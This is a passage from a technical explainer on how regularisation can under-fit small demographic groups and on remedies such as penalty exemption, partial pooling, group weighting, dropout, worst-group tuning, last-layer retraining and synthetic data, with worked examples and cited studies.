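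Performance estimates from small held-out samples can be misleading. For a group with 50 held-out members and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues trained a network to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays. For one condition, its AUC on the training data was 99.6% for both sexes, but on the test data it was 89.6% for men and 80.8% for women. The test set had only 234 images, however, and on a validation set of about 45,000 images the AUC was 68.1% for men and 68.7% for women. The network had clearly over-fitted, but there is little evidence that this harmed women more than men.

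When a model over-fits a group, a stronger penalty alone may not be enough to fix it. In the 2019 CelebA experiment, a strong penalty under average-loss training made the model under-fit the worst-performing group instead of over-fitting it. The penalty helped that group when combined with group DRO, which kept the group's examples influential during training.

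## Ways to regularise without under-fitting small groups

A developer can often avoid under-fitting a small group by changing one part of the training process and keeping the rest of the regularisation. Most of these changes reduce bias for the group but add variance, either for the group or for everyone else. To compare their effects, suppose again that individual outcomes in the running example have a standard deviation of 20 points, that λ is 100, and that the minority's true difference is 10 points.

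### Changing the penalty

The most direct remedy is to exempt the minority term from the penalty. The glmnet package gives each feature a penalty factor, and in *Pretraining and the Lasso*, Craig, Pilanci and colleagues (2024) note that a factor of zero leaves a feature unpenalised. By the residual condition, the minority's average prediction then matches its average outcome in the training data, however heavily the developer penalises the other terms.

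Exempting a minority group's coefficient from the penalty can also reduce the average error. In the earlier model with 24 irrelevant features, each present in 1% of people, the shared penalty gave an average squared error of 2.0 across the 25 coefficients and 26.3 for the minority coefficient. Exempting only the minority coefficient lowers the average to 1.1 and the minority's error to 4.0, because the penalty still suppresses noise in the other 24. Exempting all 25 would raise the average to 4.0, so the developer has to know which groups are likely to differ. Exempting the coefficient for a group's general level also leaves its interactions penalised, such as an effect specific to minority women.

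Scaling features or penalties by prevalence, as Larsson and Wallin suggest, does not require this knowledge, but it weakens the penalty on rare features that are pure noise as well as on those that matter. If the developer divides all 25 features by their standard deviations and uses the comparable λ of 400, the minority's squared error falls to 3.9, but the average squared error is 3.7.

Partial pooling uses the data to set a separate penalty for each group. It moves each group's estimated difference Δ towards a common centre θ:

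pooled estimate = c·Δ + (1 − c)·θ, where c = τ²/(τ² + v).

Here v is the variance of the group's estimate and τ² is the variance of the true differences between groups. Fairall and Glinnan (2026) derive this value of c for a known centre in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*. With a centre of zero, it gives the Bayesian version of ridge, with λ = σ²/τ². A single estimate of τ² can set the shrinkage for every group (*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, 2012).

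For the 1% minority, v is about 4. If the true differences between groups have a standard deviation of 10 points, c is 0.96, so the minority keeps nearly all of its effect. If the standard deviation is 2 points, c is 0.50, so it keeps half. The penalty on a group therefore depends on how much groups differ and no longer on hundreds of unrelated features.

Pooling can still make the estimate for an unusual group less accurate, as ridge can. In the example, when τ is 10, pooling increases the minority's expected squared error if its true difference is more than about 14 points from the centre. When τ is 2, it does so if the difference is more than 3.5 points from the centre. Estimating τ² also requires several groups, so the method is of little use when there is only one minority. Fairall and Glinnan recommend reporting results for a range of pooling strengths.

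Pooling can help measure disparities as well as make predictions. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) compared ways to estimate outcome rates for groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as race and sex. A partially pooled logistic regression was not the best method on any dataset, but it was the only one that beat both raw counts and a simpler Bayesian baseline on every dataset.

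### Giving the minority more weight

If each minority member counts w times in the loss, the effective size becomes

m = w·100 × 9,900/(w·100 + 9,900).

Setting w = 99 gives the two groups equal total weight. The effective size rises from 99 to 4,950, and the shrinkage factor rises from 0.50 to 0.98. This has the same effect on the minority term as reducing the penalty from 100 to 2.

Weighting does not make the minority's estimate less noisy, because the minority still consists of 100 people. It also adds noise to the estimates of effects the two groups share, since those 100 people now have as much influence as the other 9,900. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight, falls from 10,000 to 396, so the variance of a shared effect's estimate is about 25 times as large. For a feature that half of each group has, the standard error of an unpenalised estimate rises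 from 0.4 points to 2.0.

| Weight on each minority member | Effective size (m) | Effect kept | Squared error, true difference 10 | Squared error, true difference 2 | Variance of shared effects |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99 | 50% | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1× |
| 10 | 908 | 90% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.7× |
| 99 | 4,950 | 98% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 25× |

Equal total weight is a poor default here because a weight of 10 gives nearly all of the same benefit with a small fraction of the downside. If the true difference is only 2 points, any extra weight makes the minority's estimate worse.

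Weighting also counteracts early stopping and capacity limits. At t = 0.002, gradient descent has learned 18% of the minority's effect without weights and practically all of it with w = 99, although weighting roughly halves the largest stable step. Counting each minority member twice is enough to make the two-leaf tree split off the minority instead of separating city from country. Until the developer allows more leaves, the tree no longer accounts for the difference between city and country, so its predictions are 1.25 points too high or too low on average for everyone.

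When data are scarce, the best weight can be larger than the ratio of group sizes. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this in last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's features fixed and fits a new output layer. They analysed two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss. If the rare class has share q and there are k weights to fit per retraining example, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

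(1 − q)/q + ((1 − q)/q − 1)·k/(2q − k).

With q = 0.2 and k = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and theirs is 7. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, their formulas give these error rates:

| Method | Error, rare class | Error, common class |
|---|---:|---:|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Discard common-class examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Weight of 7 on the rare class | 5.5% | 5.5% |

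Discarding data equalises the errors mostly by raising the error on the common class. Weighting can equalise them only if the number of rare-class examples, q, is more than half the number of model weights to fit, k.

Tests on CelebA and CIFAR-10 supported the general pattern that the best weight grows as the retraining set shrinks. The formula predicted the best weight quite well on CIFAR-10 but less precisely on CelebA. To apply the formula, Stromberg and colleagues had to estimate how many dimensions of the features were in use, and they estimated only two or three. The smallest CIFAR-10 retraining sets contained just one or two rare-class images, so those results were very noisy.

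In a network that fits its training data perfectly, however, weights gradually lose their effect unless a penalty or early stopping preserves it.

### Dropout and rare features

Some forms of regularisation already penalise rare features less. Dropout on a model's inputs sets each input to zero with probability r, independently for each example, and divides the remaining inputs by 1 − r. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that in logistic regression this is approximately the same as adding a penalty on each coefficient β_j of

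½·r/(1 − r)·β_j²·Σ p_i(1 − p_i)·x_ij²,

where p_i is the predicted probability for person i and x_ij is that person's value of feature j. People for whom the feature is zero add nothing to the sum. The penalty therefore grows with the number of people who have the feature, and so does the evidence about its effect.

In linear regression, p_i(1 − p_i) becomes 1, and dropout is equivalent to normalising each feature and then applying ridge. In the running example, if features are coded 0 or 1 and the intercept never drops out, a dropout rate of 10% keeps 90% of the minority's effect and 82% of an effect that half the people share. Ridge with λ = 100 keeps 50% of the minority's effect and 96% of the shared one.

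Logistic regression has a further advantage for some rare features. The product p(1 − p) is close to zero for confident predictions, so a rare word that nearly determines the outcome is penalised very little. Wager and colleagues caution that this helps only if the feature, together with others, produces confident predictions whenever it is present. It would not help a minority group in which 60% of people have a positive outcome.

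Wager and colleagues compared dropout with a tuned L2 penalty on simulated data that they had designed to suit dropout. The data had 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 irrelevant features that were always present. Each training set had 75 examples. On test examples that contained a useful feature, dropout was 73% accurate and the L2 penalty 66%. Over all test examples, the difference was smaller, at 55% to 53%. They had scaled the features in advance, so the gain did not come from normalisation alone.

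Dropout favours rare features even without this approximation. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) derived bounds on the exact penalty, and several of them are proportional to the probability that a feature is non-zero. Both analyses concern dropout on the inputs of simple models. In deep image networks, Balestriero and colleagues found that dropout raised accuracy for some classes and lowered it for others, so developers should not assume that it protects small groups.

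### Choosing settings by worst-group results

A developer who keeps an ordinary penalty can still choose λ and the stopping time to maximise accuracy on the worst-off group in held-out data. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing models by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20%.

The difficulty is noise. If the held-out data contain 50 minority members and the model is 80% accurate on them, the standard error is

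√(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057,

or about 6 percentage points. If 20 settings were all truly 80% accurate and made unrelated errors, the best of them would appear to be about 90% accurate. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 minority members, which means 40,000 held-out records if the minority makes up 1% of them. With only 50 minority members, a developer could probably detect a penalty that lowers the group's accuracy by 20 points, but could not choose reliably between settings that differ by 3.

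*ShakyPrepend* (2026) tested tuning by worst-group loss on simulated data in which the setting with the lowest total loss was not the best for the worst-off group. This tuning improved worst-group results with 26,000 training examples but was unreliable with 260, where one method had a higher worst-group loss than when it was tuned by total loss. A sensible compromise for small samples is to use average loss to narrow the choice to a few good settings, then reject any that clearly harm a group.

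Automated hyperparameter searches can also account for fairness. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) modified three search methods and tested them on bank-account fraud and three standard fairness datasets. Compared with ordinary searches, the modified ones improved fairness by 111% on average and reduced predictive performance by 6%, with no extra training compute. Blanzeisky and Cunningham gained only 2% by tuning for underestimation, in what they call a preliminary experiment.

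Perrone and colleagues' search method estimates how likely each new setting is to meet a fairness limit, and looks for the most accurate setting that does. If the limit applies to the gap between the groups' predictions, however, the search may select a penalty that under-fits the minority. A limit on the gap in errors would be safer, provided the search also rejects models that are poor for everyone.

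### Separate models and retrained last layers

Training a separate model for each group prevents the majority from determining the minority's coefficients, but the minority's model then can't learn from the majority's data. In the running example, if half of each group has a feature, the standard error of its coefficient would be 0.4 points in a shared model and 4 points in a model trained only on the minority.

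In *To Pool or Not To Pool*, Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) analysed why sharing a model between groups reduces over-fitting to a small group. Many models that would fit the small group's noise would perform badly for the other groups, so the other groups' data rule them out. From this, they derived tighter upper bounds on over-fitting, and in simulations the bounds improved most for small groups. The bounds don't cover under-fitting, so a shared model could still under-fit the small group.

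In the pretrained lasso, Craig and colleagues fit one lasso to everyone and then a second lasso to each group. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much the second lasso relies on the first. Each group's lasso starts from (1 − α) times the shared model's prediction and multiplies the penalty by 1/α for features that the shared model dropped. The groups have fully separate models at α = 1 and almost the same model when α is near 0.

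The method was tested on 714 patients with three kinds of cancer. The table shows the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by how soon their disease returns. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Cancer | Patients | One shared model | Separate models | Pretrained lasso |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pancreatic | 72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Stomach | 258 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Prostate | 384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

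The smallest group gained most, but its test set had only about 14 patients, so the 0.76 is very uncertain. The method can also disadvantage small groups, because the first lasso will probably drop a feature that matters only to the minority. With α = 0.5, the second lasso then penalises that feature twice as heavily as one that the first lasso kept.

Retraining only the last layer of a deep network on group-balanced data takes much less compute than retraining the whole network. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested last-layer retraining on four standard image and language datasets, varying the balance of the training and retraining data separately. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data, although some researchers had reported that it helped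 even when both were equally unbalanced. Its results were also similar to those of a whole network trained on data with the same balance.

Last-layer retraining works only if the network has already learned the features that the small group needs. If strong weight decay has removed those features, a new last layer cannot restore them. On one of the two language datasets, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so exact balance is not always best.

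### More data, real and synthetic

Collecting more data from the minority reduces both bias and variance. If the developer in the running example found 9,800 more minority members, the effective size would be 4,950, the same as with a weight of 99. But the expected squared error of the minority's effect would be about 0.1, compared with 3.9 with the weight, because the estimate would be based on 9,900 people instead of 100. Even 100 more members would cut the error under ridge from 26.3 to about 12. Finding those 100 by random sampling would mean recruiting about 10,000 people, so it is usually better to recruit from the minority directly.

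When real data are unavailable, a developer can create synthetic examples. Blanzeisky and Cunningham tried three ways to add positive examples for the discriminated group in their simulated admissions data. One blended existing positive examples from that group. The other two created counterfactual examples. One of these took an admitted applicant from the favoured group and changed the group label, and the other took a rejected applicant from the discriminated group and changed the outcome to "admitted".

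The counterfactual examples worked best but could overcorrect. When Blanzeisky and Cunningham doubled the number of positive examples by changing group labels, the underestimation score ranged from 0.21 to 3.3, depending on how scarce the group and the positive outcome were. Choosing the number of new examples by cross-validation brought the score close to 1 for both kinds of counterfactual. Changing group labels also raised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive and negative cases, from 60.3% to 62.8%. On the Adult census data, the same method still predicted about 10% too many high earners among women.

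Even a score close to 1 does not mean the added examples are realistic. Changing a rejected applicant's outcome creates a false record, and changing a group label assumes that the same features lead to the same outcome in both groups. That assumption could make under-fitting worse. In the running example, relabelling copies of 100 typical majority members as minority would shrink the observed difference from 10 points to 5, about as much as the penalty does.

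### What to do without group labels

Remedies differ in when they require a person's group. The table separates training, tuning (which includes choosing when to stop) and prediction.

| Remedy | In training | In tuning | At prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling penalties by prevalence; dropout | No | No | No |
| Unpenalised group term; partial pooling | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Weighting or balancing groups; group DRO | Yes | Usually | No |
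| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | Only for the retraining data | Usually | No |
| Choosing settings by worst-group results | No | Yes | No |
| Separate models | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Extra weight on misclassified examples | No | Usually | No |

Using group membership at prediction may be unlawful, and the 2025 survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that demographic information is often missing, inaccessible or restricted by regulation. Many remedies do not need this information at prediction. Of the eight approaches that Perrone and colleagues compared, only one needed it, and it set different cut-offs for different groups.

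Several methods try to find the neglected examples without group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first misclassified. Automatic feature reweighting, which Hill and colleagues examined along with other methods, retrains the last layer with weights proportional to e^(−γ·p), where p is the first network's probability for the right answer. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues conclude that the method works because it balances the groups indirectly, and that last-layer methods without group labels probably can't do better than retraining on data balanced with the true labels.

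In the comparison in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), minimising the loss on the hardest examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% under ordinary training to 73.1%. Giving more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong raised it to 79.1%. Neither method lowered average accuracy.

However, most of these methods still use group labels for tuning. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts eight methods by the group labels they need. One uses them in training, four use them only in validation, and three, including ordinary training, use none. *Just Train Twice* reports that tuning three such methods by average accuracy sharply reduced their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Its own method held up with a tenth of the usual group-labelled validation data,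 although its results fell on CelebA with a twentieth. When there are no group labels, Yang and colleagues tune by accuracy on the worst class, which can help only when the neglected group is concentrated in one class.

Software can also infer the group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used a method that sorts examples into groups by how a model reached its predictions. On some datasets the inferred labels were too poor to use. On others, switching between inferred and true labels changed one correction method's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, though the inferred labels sometimes gave better results.

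Good worst-group results may also not hold if the makeup of the minority group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of people within CelebA's minority group at test time. The worst-group accuracy of one existing method, which had been slightly ahead on the original data, fell by about 34.7%.

None of these remedies can help if the model's inputs don't indicate who belongs to the minority. Suppose the developer in the running example removes the minority term, finds no useful proxy and gives each minority member a weight of 99. The model can then only make the same prediction for everyone, halfway between the two groups' averages. This prediction is 5 points too low for the minority and 5 points too high for the majority, and mean squared error over the whole population rises from about 401 to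 425.
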